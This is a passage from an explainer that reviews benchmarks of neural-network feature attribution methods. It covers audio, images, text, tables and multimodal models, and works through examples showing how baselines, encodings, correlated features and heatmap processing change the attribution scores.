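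The task is easier than it sounds because the word is always in the first channel. Shi and colleagues also tried moving it from channel to channel, but no network learned to recognise the words, and they dropped those results. When the channel is fixed, the network can learn to ignore the other nine in every recording by giving them small first-layer weights. The noise columns in the formula tables also have fixed positions. In both cases, finding the signal largely means finding the inputs the network hasn't learned to ignore, and slopes measure this directly.

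The scoring rule may also penalise methods that multiply by the input. A recording of one word is nearly silent for much of its length, while random noise is loud throughout. Suppose the average absolute value is 0.05 in the speech channel and 0.4 in each of the nine noise channels, and the network's slopes are ten times as large for speech as for each noise channel. Saliency then assigns 53 per cent (10/19) of the total to speech. Multiplying each slope by the average input value cuts that share to 12 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected by chance. If the noise channels do affect the output this much, 12 per cent is a fair measure of speech's contribution, but it scores much lower than saliency's result.

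Shi and colleagues suggest two other reasons for IG's poor results. An all-zero baseline may be biased, although DeepLIFT and ablation did better than IG with the same baseline. The straight line from baseline to input may also pass through inputs unlike any real data. For sound, the baseline is silence, so every point on the line is a quieter copy of the recording. These copies may still be unlike the networks' training data, because Shi and colleagues scaled every channel to the same range. The ten-step approximation is another possible cause, and it affects only IG.

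In both the audio and image tests, networks and attribution methods performed better with structured backgrounds than with random noise. On audio, a temporal convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the recording, was far more accurate than the recurrent networks and the transformer.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in their data the answer usually depends on one isolated region or channel instead of a combination of features. This matters for comparing methods because ablation and IG must differ when features interact.

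### Photographs and film reviews

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution methods on images and text, using networks that other researchers had already trained. Nine networks classified photographs, and five language models were fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The correct attributions for these photographs and reviews are unknown, so *M4* combined several substitute measures to score the methods.

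| Measure | Random scores | Grad-CAM | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the prediction as the highest-scored pixels disappear first | 0.599 | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Gap between removing the lowest-scored and the highest-scored pixels first | 0.008 | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Similarity to the method's average heatmap over several networks | – | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Error in predicting the effect of random changes (lower is better) | 3.015 | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 |
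| Success in finding a painted patch | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Each of the three methods is best on at least one measure. The top row barely separates Grad-CAM from random scores, probably because removing almost any large part of a photograph ruins the prediction. The second row corrects for this, and random scores fall to almost zero.

The bottom row shows a planted-signal test like the one in ChaosMining. Li and colleagues painted patches on some photographs, reversed their labels, and retrained the network so that it had to detect the patch. All three methods found the patch almost perfectly, so the test is too easy to rank them. IG did well here but trailed on the similar task in ChaosMining, though Li and colleagues used a longer-established network design, a conspicuous patch and a different score.

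Nevertheless, the painted-patch measure decides the overall ranking on ResNet-50. To combine the measures, Li and colleagues take each method's score, subtract the measure's average over the methods, and divide by its standard deviation. They then add up the results, reversing the sign for the error measure. This gives the tiny gap between 0.998 and 1.000 as much weight as any other. Grad-CAM comes first with a total of 1.2, nearly all of it from the painted patches. If we recalculate without that measure, SmoothGrad comes first.

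IG had a higher combined score than SmoothGrad on all five language models and on four of the five convolutional image networks. SmoothGrad scored higher on three of the four vision transformers. SmoothGrad was the worst method for all five language models but for only two of the nine image networks.

SmoothGrad's poor results on text may come from a badly chosen noise level rather than from the type of data. The method adds noise to the list of numbers that represents each word, and Li and colleagues say the right amount is hard to find. The usual rule, a fraction of the input's range, makes sense for pixels but has no obvious equivalent for words.

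LIME scored well on text, but two of the three text measures work by removing features, much as LIME does to build its explanation. Li and colleagues point out this overlap, and Han and colleagues found a similar effect on tables. LIME also did well on the third text measure. The text breakdown leaves out two of the five measures, so the combined scores for text and images aren't based on the same evidence.

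The best method also changes between versions of the same network. Grad-CAM was the best of three methods on ResNet-50 and the worst on the deeper ResNet-101. On text, an attribution method designed for transformers did best on DistilBERT, IG on the base version of BERT, and LIME on the large version. If a ranking can change when only the size of the network changes, a different ranking on another modality is weak evidence that the modality is responsible. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings changed with the evaluation settings even though all four of its datasets were photograph collections.

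### Medical tables, images and signals

IG did much better in a benchmark of medical data than in ChaosMining. *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine* (Metsch, 2025) describes BenchXAI, which covers clinical records, medical images and signals, and biomolecular data. It randomly splits each dataset into training and test sets many times, so that no result depends on a single split. IG, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftShap and GradientShap performed consistently well across the different kinds of data, while the performance of other methods varied a lot.

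The four consistent methods are closely related, because they all measure contribution relative to a baseline. DeepLiftShap averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. GradientShap is a randomised version of IG. It takes gradients at random points between baselines and noisy copies of the input, multiplies them by the distance from the baseline, and averages the results. The shared success of the four methods is therefore closer to one result than to four independent ones.

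Metsch replaces the raw scores within each sample with ranks so that different methods and data types can be compared. Ranking removes differences of scale and reduces the effect of small fluctuations, but it also discards the sizes of the scores. A photograph where one region produces nearly the whole prediction can get the same ranks as one where every region matters almost equally. Metsch leaves keeping the magnitudes and extending BenchXAI to transformers for future work.

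The BenchXAI and ChaosMining results for IG can both be correct. IG can perform reliably on medical data with one set of baselines and tests, and still come last at finding a channel of speech when run with a zero baseline and ten steps. Neither result justifies choosing IG or saliency for a new kind of data without testing the method on that data.

### Sound and video in the same model

All these studies change the network along with the modality. Audio-visual language models avoid this problem because one network takes in video, sound and text and describes the video and sound. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) studied nine such models on 300 video clips. For every word a model wrote, they measured how much of its raw score came from the video, the audio, the prompt and the words already written.

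The attribution method MALT starts from the raw score and works back through the layers. An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of information from different positions in the input, such as a patch of video or a moment of sound. MALT keeps those weights fixed, so it can split the sum exactly among the positions. Other layers multiply two signals, and MALT splits each product equally, as IG does for x₁x₂. It puts constants that belong to no position in a separate term. The pieces then add up to the raw score, with an average error of 0.11 per cent.

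Attributions can be complete even when the inputs explain less than half of the output. In one model, VideoLLaMA2.1, a median of 76 per cent of the raw score came from constants in the attention layers. MALT credits the position where the network reads a piece of information, which may not be where the information came from. For instance, words already written can carry information about an earlier sound.

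Video's total contribution was larger than audio's in all nine models, but this depends partly on the number of positions each has. For words that describe a sound, such as "crying", video supplied 26 per cent of the raw score in the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model and audio supplied 9 per cent. Per thousand positions, the contributions were 0.51 for video and 1.83 for audio. Audio contributed more per position in eight of the nine models.

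Cascone and colleagues also built a test with a known answer by swapping the soundtracks of pairs of clips, so that each clip showed one event and played the sound of another. Words for the event on the soundtrack should then draw mainly on the audio. In the smaller Qwen model, audio contributed an average of 5.90 to these words and video contributed 0.00, while for words describing the visible event, audio contributed 0.19 and video 8.32. Audio also contributed more than video to words for the soundtrack event in the other five models that produced enough of them to judge. The remaining three models rarely mentioned that event.

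The second test replaced the sound with silence or the video with black frames. If a modality has a positive contribution, removing it should lower the word's raw score. Cascone and colleagues compared MALT with other methods on three of the models by checking how often each method gave the right sign. Gradient × input did about as well as guessing, or worse. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, did about as well as MALT, and so did ALTI-Logit, which traces a word's score back through the attention layers. Gradient × input therefore seems a poor choice for these much larger networks, where attention multiplies signals at every layer, even though it agreed closely with IG on small tables.

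MALT seems at first to work better on video than on audio. For video, the sign was right for 88 to 94 per cent of words in six models and for 59 to 77 per cent in the other three. For audio, it was right for more than 80 per cent of words in only three models. In the smaller Qwen model it was right for 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

Qwen's low audio figure is due more to the test than to the attribution. When Cascone and colleagues silenced the sound, the audio contribution to words naming the source of a sound, such as "baby", fell by 0.66 on average, but the video contribution rose by 0.69. The model used the video to make up for the missing sound, and the raw score hardly changed, much as in the two-input network described earlier.

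A Shapley value deals with this by also measuring the effect of removing the sound when the video is already gone. When Cascone and colleagues checked the same attributions against Shapley values as a second reference, MALT's sign for audio was right for 95 per cent of words in the smaller Qwen model.

The Shapley reference didn't help with MiniCPM-o 4.5, where the sign was right for only 31 per cent of words. Replacing both the sound with silence and the video with black frames raised the words' median score from 106.75 to 129.38. These replacements evidently don't represent absent features in this model, so we can't tell from the low figure whether the attribution or the baseline is at fault.

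## What do other formulas and tables with known answers show?

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Unlike ordinary regression, which adjusts the constants of a function whose form is fixed in advance, it also searches for the form. Many programs use genetic programming, which starts from random formulas, keeps the ones that fit best, and recombines and alters them over many generations. To test such programs, researchers generate tables from a formula they already know.

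These tables suit attribution research because a known formula has known derivatives and path integrals. Take kinetic energy, $E=\tfrac12mv^2$, at m = 2 and v = 3. Its slopes are $v^2/2=4.5$ for mass and $mv=6$ for speed. With a zero baseline, the exact integrated gradients (IG) scores are

$$m\int_0^1\frac{(\alpha v)^2}{2}\,d\alpha=\frac{mv^2}{6}=3,\qquad v\int_0^1(\alpha m)(\alpha v)\,d\alpha=\frac{mv^2}{3}=6$$

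and they add up to the energy, 9. Ablation gives mass and speed 9 each.

Suppose IG gives mass a score of 3.5 on a network trained to predict this energy. IG gives exactly 3 on the formula, so if the integral used enough steps, the error of 0.5 comes from what the network learned. This test compares a method's score on the network with the same method's score on the formula, as Shi and colleagues did for their ChaosMining formulas. It can't show whether IG's 3 or ablation's 9 is the better answer.

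### A hundred physics equations

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, made this comparison for 100 physics equations from the Feynman benchmark, a standard test set for symbolic regression. They fitted ten kinds of model to 1,000 noise-free rows for each equation. Two were symbolic regression programs, Operon and ITEA, and the rest included linear models, tree models, nearest neighbours and a neural network. They then applied eight attribution methods, some to single rows and some to whole tables, and a method that returned random scores.

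They did not compare a SHAP value directly with a slope, because the two mean different things. Instead, they compared each method's scores on the fitted model, $a_i$, with the same method's scores on the true equation, $e_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i(e_i-a_i)^2}{\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2}$$

Symbolic regression produced the most accurate models. Between them, the two programs recovered the exact equation in about 42 per cent of cases. Their models also gave the most accurate attributions with every method except LIME, whose errors were about the same on good and bad models. LIME relies on random samples, so much of its error probably comes from the sampling rather than the models.

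Aldeia and de França also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores point in the same direction. Nearly every combination of model and method scored close to 1, which they took to mean that even inaccurate models get the direction of each effect right. For whole-table scores this is weak evidence, because two lists of positive numbers always point in broadly similar directions. Even random scores reached 0.80 to 0.90.

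IG did badly on random forests, boosted trees and nearest neighbours. When Aldeia and de França changed the input very slightly, IG's scores moved more than random scores did. The outputs of these models change in jumps. IG here estimates each slope from the outputs at two nearby points, so the estimate is zero if there is no jump between them and huge if there is one. IG was stable on smoother models, so the problem comes from using it on these models.

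Another of their measures, infidelity, multiplies the scores by a small change in the input and compares the result with the actual change in output. This favours slopes, so a contribution can be exactly right and still have poor infidelity. For x² at x = 3, reducing x by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.06. Multiplying 0.01 by the slope of 6 gives 0.06, while multiplying it by the exact IG score of 9 gives 0.09.

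Some harder formulas show that a good attribution method can give wrong answers when the model is wrong. In Korns-11, y = 6.87 + 11 cos(7.23x³), only x matters out of five columns, and none of the models that Aldeia and de França tested on it learned the formula. One formula produced by ITEA was a sum of nine cosines that used all five columns. The gradient was correct for that formula, but in some rows it was zero for x and large for one or two irrelevant columns. The median error of the gradient was 9 × 10¹⁴ for ITEA and 1.25 for Operon, whose formulas used fewer irrelevant columns.

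The result for the Pagie-1 formula, $1/(1+x^{-4})+1/(1+y^{-4})$, is harder to explain. ITEA's model predicted the formula's values almost perfectly, yet the model's SHAP scores had a cosine similarity of −0.61 with the formula's. Aldeia and de França suggest that the model differs from the formula despite its accuracy. But exact Shapley values depend only on outputs, so they would be the same for both if the outputs matched at every combination of x and y. Either the model was wrong at combinations that the test missed, or the SHAP estimates were inaccurate.

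### How scaling and encoding change the scores

Analysts choose how to prepare a table before training, and these choices can change the attributions even when the predictions are equally good. Koenen and Wright tested this with neural networks trained on additive formulas:

$$Y=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\,g(X_j)+\varepsilon$$

Here *g* is a straight line, a bent line or a function with jumps, and ε is random noise. Each column's true contribution to a row is $\beta_j\,g(x_j)$. They correlated these contributions with a method's scores across 1,000 test rows, separately for each of 12 columns, and repeated each setting 200 times.

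Koenen and Wright compared unscaled columns, columns divided by their largest absolute value, and columns standardised to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The networks were about equally accurate in all three cases. With standardised columns, most contribution methods matched the true contributions well. Without centring, methods that measure from zero did worse, especially when *g* was far from a straight line. IG and DeepLIFT performed well again when they used the column means as the baseline. Gradient × input has no adjustable baseline, so the analyst has to centre the data instead.

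Categories need a numerical code before a network can use them, and the code determines what a zero baseline means. Take a column with categories A, B and C:

| Encoding | A | B | C | What all zeros means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | category A |
| One-hot | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | no category, which never occurs |
| Dummy | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | category A |

Koenen and Wright also tried binary encoding. For each category column, they added up the scores of all the numerical columns made from it. One-hot encoding gave the most accurate contributions, and label encoding reduced accuracy for the methods that measure from zero.

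Gradients did badly throughout, and for categorical features they often correlated negatively with the true contributions. A network trained only on zeros and ones has no data between them, so its slope there can be almost anything. For linear effects, even correct gradients can't score well on this test, because the slope is the same in every row and can't correlate with contributions that vary.

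### Why the rankings still disagree

High correlations with the true contributions do not guarantee that two methods rank the columns alike. In the formula from Koenen and Wright's earlier example, Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄, the columns have means of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. For the row (−1.5, 2.1, 1, 0), exact calculation gives:

| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Top column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | X₃ |
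| Contribution from zero | −1.5 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 | X₂ |
| Contribution from the column means | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.4 | X₁ |
| Shapley value | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | X₁ |

Measuring X₂ from its mean instead of from zero subtracts 2 from its score in every row. Its two sets of scores still have a correlation of 1, but X₂ moves from first place to last in this row. X₃ has different scores in the bottom two rows because the average of X₃² is 1, while the square of its average is 0.25.

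Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues reported. Their simulation can't establish this for real tables, because its columns are independent and its formulas have no interactions, two limits they acknowledge. Under those conditions, ablation, IG and Shapley values could differ only because of their baselines and the networks' errors in learning the formulas.

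Koenen and Wright also tested whether the methods could pick out the 10 relevant columns among 20. Gradients found them almost perfectly for straight-line effects and categories, much as saliency did on the ChaosMining formulas. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many baselines, was the most reliable method overall, and methods with a single baseline did noticeably worse. One reason could be that a relevant column near its baseline gets a score near zero. But for a straight-line effect, averaging over baselines gives the same score as using their mean as the single baseline. Any advantage there must come from lower scores for irrelevant columns, which is the other reason Koenen and Wright suggest.

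### Networks with weights set by hand

A network trained on data from a known formula may not have learned that formula. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network has one simple behaviour, such as adding up weighted columns or letting one column cancel another. They compared seven versions of common attribution methods with an answer key, which they built mostly by replacing features with zero.

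The unit max(0, x − 100c) illustrates cancellation. At x = 3, the output is 3 when the switch c is 0 and 0 when c is 1. With the switch on, the slope is zero all the way from the input to the all-zero baseline, so gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT give both features a score of zero. The answer key for cancellation gives x a score of 3 and c a score of −3, because turning the switch off first raises the output by 3 and then removing x lowers it by 3. The Shapley value averages over both orders of removal and gives 1.5 and −1.5.

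In this example, the Shapley values are half as far from the key as the zeros, so their squared error is a quarter as large. The experiment gave a similar ratio, with a mean squared error of 0.055 for sampled Shapley values and 0.175 for each of the other three methods.

But the answer key depends on the order in which features are removed. If x were removed first, the output would stay at zero throughout, and both features would get zero credit. In a different network, a switch changes a column's weight, and Lee and colleagues remove the column before the switch. On that network, the three gradient-based methods had no error, while sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073. Even when a network is built by hand and its behavior is known, the experimenter still has to choose how to divide the credit.

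Lee and colleagues also test zeros that carry meaning. They argue that a heart rate of zero should get a non-zero score, because it signals to the model that the heart has stopped. But their own answer key can't give it one, because the key compares each value with a baseline of zero, and replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On the cancellation task, IG's error fell from 0.175 to 0.060, slightly below the 0.068 of sampled Shapley values. They suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes become exactly zero. A method that fails on a handmade network therefore won't necessarily fail on a trained one.

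Their tests also exposed a problem in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. One network has columns that raise the raw scores of all classes equally and so have no effect on the class probabilities. Captum's version gave these columns large attributions, with an error of 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the raw scores and then normalising the attributions across classes. Captum applied its normalisation to the probabilities but not to the raw scores. When Lee and colleagues followed the original recommendation, the error was zero. Two people who both report using DeepLIFT can therefore get different results because their code differs.

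### Single predictions and whole tables

*AGOP-IxG*, published in May 2026, checks attributions of single predictions against a known answer, then tests the same methods on real tables. Its proposed method, also called AGOP-IxG, is a filtered version of gradient × input. It collects gradients over the training data, finds the directions in which they are consistently large, and suppresses the other directions. It then multiplies the filtered gradient by each value's distance from the mean.

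The synthetic tables have 20 columns and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. The formulas are linear in one table, include terms such as sin(x₀) + x₁² in another, and consist mostly of products in a third. The benchmark ranks the columns for each correctly classified row and correlates that ranking with the true ranking.

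The real tables are Adult, used to predict whether a person has a high income, and Credit, used to predict credit card default. Neither has a known answer, so the benchmark averages each method's scores into one ranking of columns for the whole table. It then replaces the top 5 to 50 per cent of columns with their means, retrains the network and measures its accuracy. A lower area under the accuracy curve means the method found more useful columns.

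| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Nonlinear: rank correlation | Products: rank correlation | Adult: area | Credit: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |

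The rank correlations differ clearly between methods. LIME nearly matches the best method on the linear table but is far behind on the products, where a linear approximation fits poorly. The correlations are better than they look. In the linear table, 15 of the 20 columns have a true score of exactly zero. With the usual treatment of ties, a method that ranks the other five perfectly but gives those 15 slightly different scores can reach a correlation of only 0.76. For the nonlinear formulas, where a class depends on only two or three columns, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.62.

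The answer key favours some definitions over others, because on the two nonlinear tables the key is gradient × input applied to the true formula. For x₀x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 0.8), the key is (1, 1, 0.8), while exact IG from zero gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and so ranks x₂ first, which the benchmark would count as an error. But plain gradient × input also did poorly, so the key alone doesn't explain AGOP-IxG's lead. AGOP-IxG's filter assigned much less of the total score to irrelevant columns, for example 7 per cent on the linear table compared with 30 per cent for gradient × input.

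Some of the remaining error may come from the task. A label records only which class had the highest score, so a network can classify every row correctly with scores that differ from the formula's. For example, adding the same amount to all three class scores doesn't change the label.

On the real tables, the methods differ by at most 0.010. *AGOP-IxG* attributes this to the difference between explaining single predictions and ranking columns for a whole table. Averaging hides differences between rows, but the retraining test could also detect only small differences between the methods. The original network was 77.4 per cent accurate on Credit, where about 78 per cent of customers didn't default, so a model that ignored every column and always predicted no default would do as well. If accuracy had stayed at 77.4 per cent throughout the test, the area would have been 0.387, barely above the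 actual results. A retrained network can also make up for a missing column by using another with similar information.

Relevant columns are harder to find in wider tables. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, used tables with 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 columns, nearly all of them irrelevant. In one task, a row is positive when exactly one of two columns is above 0.5, so neither column is informative alone. They found that attributions from neural networks were unreliable when a few such columns were mixed with many others. With so few rows, the network may not learn the rule, and then no attribution method could recover it.

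### Correlated columns

Suppose two columns are equal in every row, and the target is their sum. Any model of the form

$$f_a=a\,x_1+(2-a)\,x_2$$

then predicts every row perfectly, whatever the value of *a*. For the row (1, 1), the contributions from zero are (2, 0) if *a* is 2, (1, 1) if it is 1, and (0, 2) if it is 0. Gradient × input, IG, DeepLIFT and ablation agree exactly on each model because all the models are linear. The attributions differ between models because they depend on outputs for inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the table.

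Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs because it fills in only plausible values. If both columns average zero, it gives (1, 1) for every value of *a*, so x₂ gets half the credit even when *a* is 2 and the model ignores x₂.

Columns that are nearly equal cause a milder version of the problem. In ordinary linear regression on two standardised columns with correlation ρ, the difference between the two estimated weights has a variance of

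$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

where *n* is the number of rows and σ² is the variance of the noise. Let the true weights be 1.1 and 0.9, with 1,000 rows and σ = 1. If the columns are uncorrelated, the estimates almost never come out in the wrong order. With a correlation of 0.98, they do so about a quarter of the time.

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this into a theorem about rankings. It uses three definitions:

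- **Faithful:** a ranking is faithful to a model if it places one column above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of columns, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of IG, which concerns the sum of the scores.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two columns in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. In the two-column example, the models with *a* = 2 and *a* = 0 are such a pair. Under this assumption, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model. A complete ranking must place one of the two columns above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model. But some model scores x₂ higher, so the ranking isn't faithful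 to that model.

If two columns play the same role in the data, swapping them inside a model gives an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. The theorem's assumption then holds whenever some model scores the two columns differently and the training method could also have produced the swapped version. The paper also argues that any random training procedure without a built-in preference will produce both orders of scores when the columns are correlated. This argument assumes that exact ties almost never occur, which the paper supports only informally.

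The theorem does not apply to a training method that always returns the same model. In the two-column example, a penalty on the sum of squared weights always selects *a* = 1, which gives a tie.

Correlated features can still have a stable ranking when their importance differs. In a table of breast cancer measurements, a tumour's worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their SHAP ranking reversed in 48 per cent of comparisons between boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and their ranking reversed in only 2 per cent of comparisons.

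Two of the paper's tables conflict, so it is unclear how different two effects must be to give a stable ranking. For columns with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, one table gives a reversal rate of 48 per cent and the other gives zero.

On the breast cancer table, column rankings were less stable for neural networks than for boosted trees. With the networks, 87 per cent of column pairs were unstable, meaning that their order reversed in more than 10 per cent of comparisons, against 37 per cent with the trees. When the researchers kept one network fixed and repeated only the SHAP sampling, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, so most of the networks' instability came from retraining. For the trees, each seed also changed which rows were in the training and test sets. With both sets fixed, 23 per cent of the trees' pairs were unstable.

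These figures describe rankings for the whole table, based on average absolute SHAP values. The proof also applies to a single row if two models score its columns in opposite orders.

*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging attributions over many models and reporting a tie when two columns can't be separated. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models brought reversals below 1 per cent. But the order of worst perimeter and worst area still reversed in 30 per cent of comparisons between 25-model averages. The paper reports a rate of zero for 50 models, but only 50 models were trained, so there was only one average and nothing to compare it with.

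## What changes when the input is an image?

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is an input of 150,528 numbers. Krishna and colleagues found almost no agreement between pixel-level heatmaps of photographs, even for methods that agreed closely on tables. The disagreement comes partly from the pixels and partly from the way software turns scores into pictures. The metrics that grade heatmaps also disagree, which makes it hard to settle which heatmap is best.

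### Why single pixels get unsteady scores

Neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal, so a network can divide the weight between them in many ways, as it can with two equal columns in a table. If two adjacent pixels both have the value 0.8, weights of 10 and −9 give them integrated gradients (IG) scores of 8 and −7.2. If both weights are 0.5 instead, each pixel scores 0.4. Both pairs of scores sum to 0.8, so disagreement over single pixels can vanish when we add up the scores within a region.

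Deep networks also have noisy gradients. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient jumps at the borders between them. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) links the speckle in saliency heatmaps to gradient shattering. As a network gets deeper, the gradients at nearby inputs become less related, until they resemble white noise. A speckled heatmap may therefore show the gradients accurately. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs have smoother gradients, so the same formula can give a clean heatmap on one network and a noisy one on another.

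Black is the usual baseline for images, and most software sets it with zeros, although zero isn't always black. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) used zeros for IG, DeepLIFT and occlusion (ablation with a sliding patch) on all its image collections. According to its settings, zero is black for retinal scans but mid-grey for satellite photographs, because the study subtracts an average colour from the photographs before the network receives them. IG therefore gives almost no score to dark tissue in a retinal scan, and no score to anything of exactly that grey in a satellite photograph.

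### From raw scores to a picture

Software usually turns raw scores into a heatmap in several steps, and any of them can change which pixels rank highest. Here are five pixels in a row, with a signed score for each colour channel:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value | Absolute sums, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, −5, 2 | 3 | 13 | 6 | 6.5 |
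| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| C | 7, 0, 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.3 |
| D | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 8.7 |
| E | −4, −4, −2 | −10 | 10 | 4 | 9.5 |

Four reasonable rules applied to the same attribution each rank a different letter first. The signed sum ranks D first, and the absolute value of that sum ranks E first. Taking absolute values before summing ranks A first, and keeping only the largest absolute value ranks C first.

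*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) averages the three colour scores instead of adding them. This doesn't change how single pixels rank, since it divides every sum by three. But averaging over the pixels in a region, rather than adding them, can change how regions of different sizes rank. A region of 1,000 pixels that score 0.1 each has a total of 100, so it ranks above a region of 100 pixels that score 0.5 each, which has a total of 50. The smaller region ranks higher if the scores are averaged.

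In the last column of the table, smoothing averages each pixel's absolute sum with those of the pixels directly beside it. Pixel A drops from first to fourth. Pixel B had no score in any channel, yet it rises from last to third because it lies between A and C.

The last step is thresholding, in which the software rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then keeps the pixels above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, B drops out of the unsmoothed row and C drops out of the smoothed one. Thresholding discards the order of the remaining pixels. The result also depends on the single highest score. If A's absolute sum were 130 instead of 13, the ranking would be the same but only A would pass the cut-off. When the scores are signed, rescaling also turns the most negative score into 0. With the signed sums above, the blank pixel B ends up at 0.53 and passes the cut-off.

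Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how much the threshold can matter for chest X-rays. They trained three networks and made heatmaps partway through training and again near the end, using LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They measured the overlap (IoU) between the early and late heatmaps after thresholding them at 0.2, and also the correlation between them without a threshold.

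| Network | LayerCAM: IoU | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: IoU | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting stress that InceptionV3 has the most stable heatmaps by one method and DenseNet201 by the other. Their table shows a larger reversal, because with either method, ranking the three networks by correlation gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by IoU.

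Mask size may explain the high IoU. A cut-off as low as 0.2 can keep large areas of both heatmaps, and large masks overlap even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated masks that each cover 87 per cent of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.77. Without the mask sizes, we can't tell whether InceptionV3's heatmaps stayed in place.

### Five ways to remove a patch

Ablation can give conflicting results for the same image depending on what replaces the removed part. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) kept the network fixed and varied only the replacement and the patch's shape. Their network maps floods in satellite radar images of 512 by 512 pixels. Water looks dark in these images because it reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite.

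Schlegel and Hänsch replaced patches of 32 by 32 pixels, comparing five replacements. For each patch, they measured how much the probability of water fell, on average, over the rest of the area the network had labelled as water. A positive score means the patch supported the prediction. "Background" here means everything that isn't water.

| Replacement | Resulting heatmap |
|---|---|
| The lowest value in the image channel | high scores almost everywhere, usually higher on background than on water |
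| The average background value | water scores positive in some scenes and negative in others |
| One value drawn from the pixels around the patch | similar to the average background value, with more local variation |
| A patch from another image | similar to the average background value, with more contrast between water and background |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | high scores along the water's edge and on narrow rivers |

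The lowest value is this dataset's equivalent of black, and it resembles water. Putting it over dry land adds false water, so the prediction gets worse and the land gets a high score. The two random replacements behave like the average background because most of the pixels they draw from are background. Shuffling a patch keeps its brightness but destroys its shape, which matters most where water meets land. These heatmaps differ because each replacement removes different information, so more random samples wouldn't make them agree.

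The difference between positive and negative scenes results partly from how Schlegel and Hänsch grouped them. They sorted the scenes into five groups using properties that included the average scores of water and background with the average-background replacement.

Patch size also affects the scores. A square of 128 by 128 pixels covers a sixteenth of the image and can contain a narrow river and both its banks, so its single score mixes the two. Squares of 8 by 8 pixels separate the river from its banks, but each square has little effect on the prediction, and covering the image takes 4,096 runs of the network instead of 16. Super-pixels that follow the riverbank avoid much of the mixing.

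Schlegel and Hänsch then tested which heatmaps matched the network's behaviour. They deleted patches in order of their scores and measured how accurately the network mapped the water. Replacing patches with random noise, a common choice, failed because the network mistook noisy land for water, so they replaced water with the average background and background with average water. When the heatmaps gave water the lowest values, the water map stayed fairly accurate until at least 60 per cent of the patches had been replaced, but its accuracy collapsed early when they ranked water highest.

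This test may favour the heatmaps that rank water highest, because it scores the predicted water and painting over the water removes it. Schlegel and Hänsch also caution that shuffling breaks up the edges of small ponds, which gives patches with ponds high scores. Deleting those patches also deletes water, so the heatmap passes the test even though the high scores came from the broken edges.

### Heatmaps of slightly altered photographs

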